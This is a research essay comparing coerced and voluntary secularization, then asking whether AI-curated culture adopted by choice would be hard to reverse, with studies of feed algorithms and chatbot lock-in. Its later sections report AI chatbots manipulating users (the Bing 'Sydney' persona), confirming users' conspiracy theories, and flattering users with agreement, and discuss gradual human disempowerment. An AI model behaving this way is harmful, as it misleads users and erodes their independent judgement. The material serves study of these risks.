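East Germans stayed secular after their government stopped pressing them, whereas many Russians took up religion again, so force alone cannot explain both outcomes. Still, there are good reasons to expect people to abandon an imposed change sooner than a chosen one. They may have hidden their real beliefs and waited. They may have resented the pressure so much that they grew more attached to what the government wanted them to drop. Or they may have complied only to keep a job or a school place, and have no reason to continue once the threat ends. Researchers have tested versions of all these ideas, though mostly outside religion.

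### Hidden beliefs

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that preference falsification explains why some revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a government can seem secure when it has little support. A slight rise in the opposition's apparent size may then be enough to bring the government down.

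The same reasoning applies to churchgoing under an atheist government. Suppose that ten families in a village all still believe. One goes to church whatever the risk. Two would go if at least two other families already did, and the remaining seven would need three, four, five and so on up to nine. Only the first family goes, so an inspector reports that the village has given up religion. Then one of the two cautious families decides that one other family is enough. Two families now attend, which is enough for the second cautious family to join them. Three are enough for the next family, and this continues until all ten attend, even though nobody's faith has changed and only one family has become braver.

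If private belief survives, religion should make most of its return soon after the penalties end. Russia roughly fits this pattern. The 1937 census found that more than half of Soviet adults still called themselves believers after twenty years of persecution, and much of the later revival took place in the 1990s. East Germany doesn't fit, because surveys in 1992 found little hidden faith there.

Hiding a belief may also make it less common over time. *State Coercion and Control Aversion* (Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2020) argues that this happens to the dislike of being controlled. Where showing that dislike is dangerous, people underestimate how many others share it, and fewer acquire it because people tend to adopt attitudes that seem common. The same could happen to religion. A mother who prays only when her children are asleep keeps her own faith but does not teach it to them. Preference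 falsification would then make a forced change easy to reverse at first but much harder to reverse a generation later.

However, the length of communist rule cannot be the whole explanation. Russia had lived under communism for about seventy years and East Germany for about forty, yet Russia had the religious revival. Either Russians passed on more of their religion in secret than East Germans did, or much of the religion that appeared in Russia after 1990 was new.

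### The urge to resist

*A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory* (Rosenberg and Siegel, 2018) defines psychological reactance as a motive to restore a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. A teenager with no interest in church might want to go once a teacher forbids it. If reactance is strong, an attack on religion should leave people more attached to it than before.

Most experiments on reactance use messages rather than penalties. *Message effects on psychological reactance* combines 33 studies from 2005 to 2024 and finds that wording which threatens people's freedom increases reactance compared with milder wording. The correlation is 0.20, so the wording accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in reactance between people. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier research disagreed about how much reactance affects persuasion. Experiments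 with messages are also a poor guide to how people react to a state that can keep their children out of university.

The economist Vasiliki Fouka studied the prohibition of German in American schools. In 1900, German immigrants and their children made up more than a tenth of the American population, and many of the children were taught partly in German, at church schools or bilingual public schools. After the United States entered the First World War, German speakers came under suspicion. A mob in Illinois hanged a man named Robert Prager, and the governor of Iowa wanted only English spoken on trains and over the telephone. Between 1917 and 1923, 23 states restricted foreign languages in elementary schools. Indiana and Ohio passed laws aimed specifically at German that also applied to private and church schools.

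In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) compared the children of German immigrants in those two states with similar children across the border in Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws. She also compared children young enough to be at school during the ban with people who had already left school. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of constant differences between the states and of changes shared by a whole generation. Suppose 10 percent of the older men volunteered for the army in both pairs of states, but among the younger men, 4 percent volunteered where there had been a ban and 12 percent elsewhere. Volunteering fell by 6 points in the states with the ban and rose by 2 in the others, so the estimated effect of the ban is a drop of 8 points.

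Her findings were close to that. The law was supposed to make German-Americans more American, but those who had been at school under the ban were 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War. They were also 6 to 9 points more likely to marry someone of German descent, and they gave their children more German names, a shift equivalent to going from Ted to Adelbert. People with only one German parent showed no such shift in the names they chose, which were if anything less German.

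Fouka attributes the reaction to parents making up at home for what the schools no longer taught. It was strongest where Germans were a small minority and children would not pick up the culture from their friends, and where there were many Lutherans, who cared most about schooling in German. The ban did not reduce the time children spent in school, so poorer education cannot account for the results. It also did not affect volunteering among Italian-Americans, who had no comparable network of schools to lose.

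The estimates come from only four states, and the one for marriage is the least secure. Fouka reassigned the laws at random 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce effects as large, and the results for names and volunteering held up better than the result for marriage. Warren, in *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration*, gives the marriage effect as only about one point on a base of 40 percent, perhaps from another version of the paper. The published version of *Backlash* (Fouka 2020) still reports all three effects. Warren also describes a study of English-only laws and immigrant children in general, in which Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer found very little average effect on fluency, schooling or army service. The backlash may have been limited to Germans, whose language the laws had singled out.

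In 1923 the Supreme Court struck down the bans on teaching German in private schools. Most church schools did not bring German back, and the number of high school students learning it never returned to its pre-war level. So a ban that lasted only a few years made people feel more German but permanently ended much of the teaching of German. Similarly, after communism many more Russians called themselves Orthodox, but few went to church. Resentment seems to protect an identity better than a practice, perhaps because a practice needs teachers, buildings and a weekly habit.

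Ending the laws did not restore the conditions of 1914, though. German immigration had peaked in the 1890s, and the war had made the language unpopular. Some German teaching would probably have disappeared even without the laws.

Fouka (2023), in *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, lists cases in which schooling made people more alike, such as nineteenth-century France, and cases in which it backfired, including Turkey's secularization of education and the Germanization of schools in Prussia. She concludes that such policies work better when people can realistically meet the state's demands, gain a lot by doing so, and face strict enforcement. East Germany met all of these conditions. A family only had to send a 14-year-old to a ceremony, the reward was a better chance of higher education, and officials followed up with those who refused. On this evidence,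 the East German government may have avoided a backlash because it asked for little and enforced it thoroughly.

### Resistance to control in East and West Germany

Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer tested whether living under coercion changes how people respond to it. In 2011 they recruited 721 Germans, mostly university graduates with jobs, to play an online game. One player, the agent, chose an effort level from 1 to 10. More effort cost the agent money but earned the other player, the principal, much more. At level 1 the agent received 99 units and the principal 1, and at level 7 each received 75. The principal could let the agent choose freely or require an effort of at least 2 or 3.

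Some people work less when they are forced to work. Someone who would freely have chosen an effort level of 5 may drop to 3 when the person in charge demands at least 3. Researchers call this control aversion. It resembles the idea that force leaves people with no inner reason to comply, because here force removes a willingness they already had.

| Group | Average effort, no minimum | Average effort, minimum of 3 |
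|---|---|---|
| East Germans born before 1980 | 3.58 | 4.50 |
| West Germans born before 1980 | 3.86 | 3.79 |
| East Germans born in the 1980s | 3.33 | 3.63 |
| West Germans born in the 1980s | 3.07 | 3.57 |

A minimum effort of 3 forces anyone who would have chosen 1 or 2 to work harder. Among older West Germans, average effort did not rise, so others must have cut theirs in response. Older East Germans did not react this way on average. Without a minimum, East and West Germans worked about equally hard, so the easterners were not simply less willing to begin with.

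More than twenty years after the regime fell, East Germans who had lived under coercion resisted control least, whereas they should have resisted it most if coercion built up resentment. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer suggest that people come to accept what they are used to. This would help explain why older East Germans, once free to return to church, mostly did not see doing so as reclaiming a freedom.

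The experiment is modest evidence. Only 47 older East Germans and 73 older West Germans played as agents, and about half of the easterners had dropped out of the analysis by the tenth round. The difference between all easterners and all westerners was statistically significant only in the first five rounds. Playing a game for a small chance of winning a few hundred euros is also very different from deciding what to believe about God.

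Younger East and West Germans reacted similarly to control. The effect of coercion on attitudes to control therefore lasted in the people who had lived under it but hardly passed to their children, whereas its effect on religion passed on very efficiently. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer cite work by Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn that may explain part of this. Traditions last when each generation lives in conditions like its parents' and fade when conditions change, because the parents' ways become less useful. After 1990, young East Germans needed independence at school and at work and could learn it there. Nothing in daily life required them to learn a religion, and most of their parents' generation had none to teach.

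### Does choosing something change people's minds more?

An experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) seems to support the idea that people's beliefs change more deeply when they choose the change. Students at Stanford spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks had been enjoyable. When they later rated how enjoyable the tasks had really been, on a scale from −5 to 5, the students paid $1 gave an average of 1.35 and those paid $20 gave −0.05.

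According to Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, saying something one does not believe is uncomfortable. A student paid 20 dollars to say that dull tasks were enjoyable knows he said it for the money. A student paid 1 dollar lacks that excuse, so he relieves the discomfort by deciding that the tasks were not so bad. Similarly, an East German who skipped confirmation to get into university would know why she did it and could keep her faith. A Quebecer who stopped going to Mass without such pressure would have to find a reason in himself, and might conclude that he had never believed very much.

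Later researchers varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their payment. They had people argue for something they opposed, reminding some that they could refuse and simply instructing the others to do it. Those reminded that they could refuse usually moved further towards the view they had argued for. But the experiments were small. One by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper in 1983 had ten people in each condition and found an effect about five times the typical size in social psychology.

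Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a version of that experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In most laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for higher tuition fees. The experimenter told the first, free-choice group that taking part was voluntary and had them sign a form confirming that they understood this. The experimenter told the second group to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other university policies. Most students had rated their opinion of the fee increase on a scale from 1 to 9 at least a week earlier.

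| Condition | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Change in support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse, argued for it | 6.50 | +1.00 |
| Told to argue for it | 4.44 | +0.97 |
| Free to refuse, wrote on other topics | 6.91 | +0.47 |

The students who were given a choice felt freer, but their opinions moved no further than those of the students who were simply given an instruction. Leaving out people who refused or who argued the wrong side made no real difference. Arguing for the policy had a small effect whether or not students had a choice, raising support by about half a point more than writing about something else did. Both groups also reported feeling more conflicted than the students who wrote about something else. Vaidis and colleagues think the students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

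This removes much of the psychological support for the claim that people hold more firmly to what they choose. It also suggests how compulsory activities might change minds. East German children spent a year preparing for the Jugendweihe and repeated socialist arguments at school. If the replication is a guide, being required to repeat those arguments would not have stopped them from coming to agree.

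The experiment is a limited model of either history. The students who received an instruction faced no punishment, and their average answer of 4.44 indicates that many felt partly free. They wrote for at most five minutes and gave their opinion straight afterwards, so the experiment did not test whether opinions formed under free choice would have outlasted the others. The laboratories varied choice rather than payment, so they did not directly repeat Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment.

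### How a temporary push can have a permanent effect

A change can last for reasons unrelated to force. People go to church partly because others do. Their friends are there, the choir has enough voices, and their neighbours expect it. Once most people have stopped going, someone who would have joined a full church may not want to attend.

The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf modelled choices of this kind. In a simple version, each person either practises or does not. Average behaviour, m, is 1 if everyone practises, −1 if nobody does and 0 if half do, so the share practising is (1 + m)/2. Society is at rest when

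m = tanh(1.5m + b)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The number b is outside pressure, positive if it favours religion and negative if it discourages it. The value 1.5 represents how strongly people conform, and is illustrative rather than drawn from data on churchgoing.

With no outside pressure (b = 0), there are two stable solutions. One is m = 0.86, where 93 percent of people practise. There, 1.5m is 1.29 and tanh(1.29) is 0.86 again, so people's response to what others do keeps practice at that level. The other, by symmetry, is m = −0.86, where 7 percent practise. The two societies contain the same kinds of people under the same outside pressure and differ only in what everyone else is doing. An even split also satisfies the equation, but it is unstable, and a few more or fewer people practising would send the share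 up to 93 percent or down to 7.

If outside pressure turns slowly against religion, practice falls little at first, from 93 percent to 90 percent when b reaches −0.1 and to 82 percent at −0.2. The high state survives as long as a small drop in practice causes a smaller further drop. The model multiplies a small drop by 1.5(1 − m²), which reaches 1 when m is 0.577, or 79 percent practising. Putting that value back into the equation gives b = 0.658 − 0.866, or about −0.21. Beyond that point each drop causes a larger one, the high state no longer exists, and practice falls to about 4 percent.

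Removing the pressure does not restore the high state, an effect called hysteresis. When b returns to 0, practice rises from 4 percent to only 7 percent and stays there, because nearly everyone is now responding to empty churches. Restoring the high state would take enough pressure in favour of religion to push b above +0.21.

The model does not distinguish between a threat and an attraction. A ban on church schools and a better way to spend Sunday both lower b. Suppose people respond each year to the previous year's average, starting from 93 percent. The table compares a harsh push with a mild one.

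| Outside pressure (b) | Years it lasts | Practising when it ends | Where practice settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 64% | 93% |
| −1 | 2 | 24% | 7% |
| −0.3 | 8 | 58% | 93% |
| −0.3 | 9 | 47% | 7% |

Harsh and mild pressure can each cause a decline in religious practice that is either permanent or completely reversible. The decline is permanent if practice has fallen below half by the time the pressure ends, and reversible otherwise. Harsh pressure pushes practice below half sooner, but mild pressure also does so if it lasts long enough. A population that starts closer to that threshold needs less pressure, which may partly explain why East Germany, where religious practice was already weak, became permanently secular while Poland's churches stayed full.

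Storm and Voas found that people's attendance depends on how religious their country is, as well as on their parents, which suggests that conformity of this sort exists. But the model's result depends on how strong that conformity is. If the 1.5 were 1 or less, there would be only one resting point for any value of b, and practice would always return to where it started once the pressure ended. The model also leaves out generations. It implies a sudden fall followed by a plateau, which resembles East Germany around 1958 much more than the slow decline across Western Europe, where broken habits and weak religious transmission probably matter as much as conformity.

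Force could also matter in a way the equation ignores. If villagers know that their neighbours stay away from church out of fear, an empty church is not evidence that nobody wants to go, so they might be less inclined to follow their neighbours' example. This effect would disappear once staying away had become a habit and children no longer knew that it began with fear.

### Only one of the causes has ended

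Communist pressure ended between 1989 and 1991, but the developments that may have caused Quebec's religious decline, such as affluence, longer schooling and the welfare state, are still present. The comparison so far has not accounted for this difference.

Russia has had a partial religious revival and Quebec has not, but this is not evidence that voluntary secularization lasts longer than coerced atheism. Russia's revival followed the end of state coercion, whereas the causes of Quebec's secularization are still present. The comparison therefore does not show whether religion would recover in Quebec if those causes ended.

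In the conformity model, Quebec might be stuck in a state of low religious practice that would persist even if outside pressure (b) returned to zero. Alternatively, b might still be well below zero, and practice could recover if b rose. Either would produce the empty churches Quebec has today, and another fifty years of low attendance under the same conditions would not help tell them apart.

The former communist countries are also an imperfect test, because force was not the only possible influence on religion there. Communist governments built schools and hospitals and moved people into cities, and these changes remained after 1989. In Russia, economic security disappeared along with the penalties for worship, and its loss may have pushed people towards religion. East Germans, by contrast, joined one of the richest welfare states in the world, where Protestants and Catholics were already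 drifting away from their churches. The lack of a religious revival in East Germany might therefore have the same cause as in Quebec.

West Germans have also lived with affluence and a welfare state, so comparing East and West Germany controls for much of what the two regions share, as Fouka's comparison of neighbouring states did. The German comparison gave no sign that the forced part of the decline was reversing in the East. No equivalent comparison exists for Quebec, because it would require a society that had secularized in the same way and then lost its prosperity and public services, with nobody pressing its people to be religious or secular.

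A defender of the original hypothesis could reply that this difference is why voluntary secularization lasts longer. Governments that rule by force have to keep devoting resources to it, and they sometimes fall. People rarely vote to give up hospitals, pensions or free schooling, so a religious decline caused by these services is likely to last. That may well be right, but it would mean that the decline in Quebec lasts because its causes do. It would not show what Quebecers would do if those causes were gone.

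## Why might willingly adopted AI-curated culture be hard to reverse?

AI-curated culture could last because people do not want to give it up, like the public services that may have kept Quebec secular. Such culture consists of news, entertainment, advice and conversation that AI systems select or produce for each person. Most people adopt it because they enjoy it or find it useful, without a government forcing them to. The two main arguments that it would be hard to reverse are not about religion, so the comparison with secularization is this report's inference.

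### Ideas that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, even if no AI system seizes power. Its argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to carry them. A song survives only while people sing or play it, and a political doctrine needs believers who persuade others. An idea that ruins its carriers therefore tends to die out with them. For example, a sect that forbids its members to have children has to keep finding converts.

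AI could remove this limit on how harmful ideas can become, because it can take over every role that people play in culture. It can write a song, decide who hears it and discuss it with the listener afterwards. An idea could then keep spreading even if the people who adopted it did badly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, nonetheless agrees that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this may no longer hold once AI does their work.

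Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people would go along with the change. Personal attention has always been expensive because a tutor or confidant has time for only a few people. AI systems can offer it to millions at once for little money. Network effects add to the attraction, since a service becomes more useful as more people join. Societies also need time to develop cultural "antibodies", the customs and habits of suspicion that protect people from harmful novelties. It took years for people to learn to distrust emails saying they had won a lottery. If AI produces new kinds of content faster than people learn to handle them, these defences will keep developing too late.

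*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) gives a small example of an idea that AI may have helped spread. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that long conversations could bring out a volatile, manipulative character called Sydney. Users and journalists published the conversations, which could then enter the data that companies use to train later models. Researchers found it easy to get other companies' models to behave similarly. Sahoo concludes that AI training, not people, spread the character, but people still did much of the spreading, since users provoked Sydney and journalists made it famous.

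### A change that conceals itself

Sahoo argues that cultural change is especially hard to resist because it is hard to notice. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting, but they judge a culture by preferences they learned from it. If AI gradually changes what they want, they will not feel that they have lost anything. In an earlier paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Sahoo writes that values supporting human welfare could vanish from view "not through suppression but because they fail optimization". For instance, people might stop hearing about a local choir, without anyone banning it, because recommendation systems show them things that hold their attention longer.

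East Germany offers a parallel. The essayist who had a Jugendweihe after the Berlin Wall fell did not envy friends who chose confirmation. A devout grandmother might have seen a great loss, but the essayist had grown up without the faith needed to see it that way.

The same example shows that the argument is hard to test, because it fits any reaction people might have. Someone who has lost something valuable without knowing it feels no more loss than someone who has lost nothing. Sahoo predicts contented users, but users would also be contented if the new culture suited them. If people did protest, a defender could say that AI had not yet changed their preferences enough.

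Sahoo's proposed index of human influence over culture would help because it does not depend on how people feel. One part divides the time people spend socialising with other people by the total time they spend socialising with people or AI. Someone who talks to people for 18 hours a week and to a chatbot for 2 scores 0.9, and would score 0.5 if the hours became 10 and 10. Other parts measure the human share of popular works, the human share of decisions about what to recommend, and the diversity of what AI produces. The index could show that AI was replacing people but not that anyone was worse off. Sahoo also concedes that a community might deliberately choose a culture with a low score, and sees no clean solution.

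*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people notice. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could give people false beliefs, or in which people let the chatbot make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

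Users' reactions depended on the kind of harm. In about 50 cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written or coached them to write, and many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and appeared to act on them, and most went on believing, unaware that they had been harmed.

But the researchers could check the conspiracy theories against the facts, and no similar check exists for a change in taste or values. They found no clear case in these conversations of the chatbot distorting a user's moral judgement, which could mean that it did not happen or that nobody noticed. The study also looked at single conversations, whereas Sahoo's argument concerns whole societies over many years.

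### Do AI systems and their users reinforce each other's beliefs?

A chatbot learns from what people write and then influences what they write next. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback could lock a whole population into false beliefs that later evidence would hardly change.

In the model, a group of users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number, such as a city's average temperature. In each round, every user takes a new, imperfect measurement. The AI combines the users' views and reports the result, and the users revise their views in response. They mistakenly treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier views. As a result, they count the same evidence twice and become too confident, and the AI then learns from their overconfident views.

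The outcome depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's view, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other side's stated confidence in full. One unit of confidence in the AI's report adds λ₂ to the confidence of each user. The AI then takes λ₁ times that amount from each of them. If there are N − 1 users, the original unit comes back as

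(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

The table shows what this means for 100 users, when both sides give each other the same weight.

| Weight (λ₁ and λ₂) | What one unit becomes after one loop | After ten loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 |

If the result of one loop is below 1, recycled evidence fades, and the group approaches the truth as new measurements arrive. If it is above 1, the earliest measurements keep a large share of the weight however many new ones arrive, because they have been recycled most, and the group becomes more and more certain of a slightly wrong number.

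The theorem does not show how wrong the group will be. If 100 users make independent errors, most of the errors cancel out, and the belief they settle on could be very close to the truth. A bias that many users shared from the start would be more serious. The model also requires a correct answer, which may not exist for questions of taste. As Qiu and colleagues note, people may also give less weight to a source that speaks for a very large group.

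The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played ordinary people, who repeatedly consulted another copy as an expert. The expert's opinions came from the group. On all four topics, taken from an online debating forum, the group ended near one extreme. Opinions about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg started in two opposing camps, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, and gathered around 0.9. But the researchers set how much the simulated people trusted the expert, and gave them no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

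The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and two of the models behind ChatGPT, recorded over a year on a free website. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the older GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, as would be expected if each new version repeated users' own views back to them. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

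Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. People's messages may also become less varied even if their beliefs do not. For example, a student who starts using a chatbot mainly for one ethics course may write about fewer moral questions without changing any opinions.

Three papers from 2026 suggest that AI's effect on opinions depends on which AI people use and how they use it. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* started with simulated people divided evenly between two extreme opinions. Those running on Meta's Llama model drifted towards agreement unless they heard only from people like themselves, while those running on Google's Gemma were still evenly divided after 100 rounds. In the simulated discussions of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, AI changed opinions most when it tailored its arguments to each person,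 whereas AI instructed to be neutral pulled extreme groups towards the middle. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* examines an AI system that edits the messages people send one another. The effect of a slight bias in its editing can grow as people exchange views, even if the AI never changes.

Personalization makes a self-strengthening loop harder to start in Qiu and colleagues' model, but does not rule it out. With one user and one AI, N − 1 equals 1, so the loop starts only if λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, which requires at least one side to trust the other's view more than its own. An AI system that agrees with whatever its user believes might meet that condition. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations that risked giving people false beliefs. Users looked for confirmation, the chatbot supplied it, and users built on it, usually with increasingly distorted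 results. Qiu and colleagues therefore think personalization would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

### How does this compare with leaving religion?

Nobody forced Quebecers to stop going to Mass, so they had no persecutor to defy and no end to persecution that would let them return. People who choose an AI-curated feed have no persecutor either, but they may come to resent the company that owns the feed and profits from their attention. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people to reflect on what is happening, organise against it and resist pressure, which could slow or reverse the trend. The public disagreement about AI that he describes is also evidence that the change is not completely hidden.

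Resentment might not achieve much, however. The ban on German in American schools strengthened people's German identity, but most of the teaching never came back. A backlash against AI could similarly leave many people proud to prefer human-made culture but still using their AI-curated feeds.

Voluntary secularization and AI-curated culture can both disrupt the passing of culture from one generation to the next. Children learn religion from other people, as well as how to argue with friends, play an instrument or enjoy a long novel. If children take their questions and confidences to AI, parents and teachers will have fewer chances to pass these things on.

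Most adults still remember life without AI-curated culture, because it has spread much faster than secularization did. That memory should make a return easier, since they would not have to learn everything from scratch, but it may not be enough. Many adults in Quebec in 1975 also knew the old religious practices, and as a group they did not go back to them.

Secularization left behind the means of relearning religion. Bibles stayed in print, and clergy and small groups of believers remained, so a French adult who wants to be baptised today can find someone to teach her. AI-curated culture would also leave an enormous stock of books, films and recordings, but it might leave fewer people who earn a living by writing, editing or performing, and fewer who are used to finding things to read, watch or hear for themselves. People might also depend on AI to return to culture that it doesn't curate.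 Someone who wants to rely less on AI for advice, for example, may well begin by asking a chatbot how to do it, and although the chatbot could teach this very well, it would be choosing what the person learns.

The greatest difference between Quebec's secularization and AI-curated culture is probably that companies own the systems that do the curating. No bishop or minister could have quickly refilled Quebec's churches in 1970, but a company can change what hundreds of millions of people see within a day, and a legislature can require it to. People's tastes might not change back as quickly. Researchers can study this by taking away a feed or an AI system and observing what users do. A government that can order companies to promote human-made work can also order them to hide criticism of the government, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that state regulation of culture may backfire.

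Secularization also gave people in the same place a shared new norm, and each person who stopped going to church made it easier for others to stop. AI-curated culture may not produce a shared norm, because people rarely see one another's feeds. Conformity could keep everyone on the same service without giving them the same tastes. It is unclear how much variety would survive. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which older recommendation systems created echo chambers, other studies with conflicting results, and inconclusive reviews. Variety would preserve minorities from whom others could learn, but it could also leave people with so little in common that they would struggle to organise a return to any earlier culture.

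### Is adoption still willing if opting out is costly?

Suppose the families at a school start letting AI assistants arrange their children's parties, lifts and homework groups. The first families join because it saves them time. Once nearly everyone has joined, the last family's daughter starts missing invitations, so her parents reluctantly join too. Kulveit and colleagues expect opting out to bring disadvantages like this.

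Competition at work may add to the pressure. Sharma and colleagues argue that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with AI systems acting on their own. If these teams are faster or cheaper, a translator who refuses to use AI may lose her clients to them, even if she thinks their translations are worse.

The last family and the translator both act voluntarily by the standard applied to Quebec, because no state punishes them for refusing. But they are much like a Quebecer of the 1950s who went to Mass to avoid the neighbours' disapproval. That kind of compliance can end quickly once the pressure eases.

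Penalties for refusing therefore make it harder for any one person to leave, but they also create reluctant users who would gladly leave if others did. These users resemble the hidden dissenters in Kuran's account of revolutions, and a school-wide rule could let them all leave at once, whereas enthusiastic users would first have to change their minds. The reluctance may fade, though. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer suggested that people come to accept the control they are used to, and children who have only ever known AI-arranged friendships may not see any alternative to miss.

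### The critics' best case

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would keep control of culture through what they buy. Even if AI produces most of the supply, people will still own the wealth, so producers will have to offer what people want. On this argument, AI products that exploit psychological weaknesses will leave their users visibly worse off, while people who choose better products will gain status and influence, and others, including the next generation, will copy them. The paper also argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment require either AI that pursues aims nobody intended or a small group that gains power over everyone else.

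The author also points out that culture has often changed radically because an older generation died, but does not expect this to happen with AI. If people lived much longer, that would be an important difference from secularization, which in most of Western Europe advanced mainly as younger generations replaced older ones.

A commenter also argues that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, although he undermined the aristocracy, because few of the aristocracy's defenders were as witty. AI could make wit abundant, so even if only 1 percent of AI-made content favoured human interests, it might be as entertaining as the rest, and people who found it more appealing could choose it.

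In a reply to the notes, someone who appears to be Kulveit objects that culture largely determines what people want to buy, so whoever produces most of it can shape demand without being rich. The reply cites anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in the United States and are run by people in India and Pakistan who often have very little money. The critic answers that people will own the AI systems too, and so will still control what shapes their preferences. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would be in control, but it is less reassuring for ordinary users, who own neither the feed nor the company behind it.

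Copying people who flourish also works only if the harm is visible and some people escape it. A man who loses sleep to his feed can compare himself with a friend who doesn't. But if nearly everyone has fewer close friends than their grandparents had, people will find it much harder to find someone to copy. People may also like what harms them. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment more favourably than average, so a company that trained its AI on such ratings could make the problem worse. In the critical notes, the writer tried arguing the other side and was more convinced than expected by a similar story, in which companies sell flattering AI because customers prefer it to the truth.

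Other critics question whether losing influence would be bad. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's (2025) post presenting the paper, noted that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that people do not generally regard this as bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI that served people well might make better decisions than they do, so refusing to hand over control could be a serious mistake. Many secular Quebecers would presumably also say that they are better off without the Church's influence.

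Finally, the critics argue that gradual change gives people time to respond. Quebec's Church had decades to respond and still could not stop attendance from falling. But it did not control the causes of the decline, and most Quebecers did not want to reverse it. Companies and governments can change AI systems directly, so the critics' argument depends mainly on whether enough people would want them to.

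## What happens when a chosen feed or AI companion is taken away?

The direct way to test whether a change is reversible is to remove its cause. Nobody can do this with Quebec's hospitals and pensions, but researchers can switch off a feed or block a chatbot for a few weeks. Companies have also, in effect, run unplanned experiments by altering or withdrawing AI systems that people had grown fond of.

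### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The closest thing to such a test for a feed took place on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023 its users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

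The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The differences are in percentage points.

| At the end of the experiment | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
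| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, while switching it off had no detectable effect. Switching it on shifted an index of all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a ranking of 100 people to about 55th place. Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility to the other party. A summary by the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such deeper identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

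The researchers never switched the same person's algorithm on and then off, so we can't conclude that the algorithm changed people's minds and that removing it failed to change them back. People in the right-hand column had already been using the algorithmic feed, in some cases perhaps since Twitter introduced it in 2016. It may have changed their opinions years earlier or not at all. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for these differences, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may also differ in ways they could not measure, such as how much control people like to have.

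There is evidence of how an effect could outlast the algorithm. Suppose a woman follows 50 accounts, and the algorithm shows her posts by a campaigner she has never heard of. She starts following him and four others like him. When she goes back to the chronological feed, the algorithm stops suggesting new accounts, but she still sees posts from all 55 she follows.

Something like this seems to have happened on X. Using a browser extension that some participants installed, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm. Those feeds contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study, so the exact figure is uncertain. According to the university's summary, the followed accounts explain the asymmetry, but in the paper, the researchers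 claim only that these accounts help to explain it.

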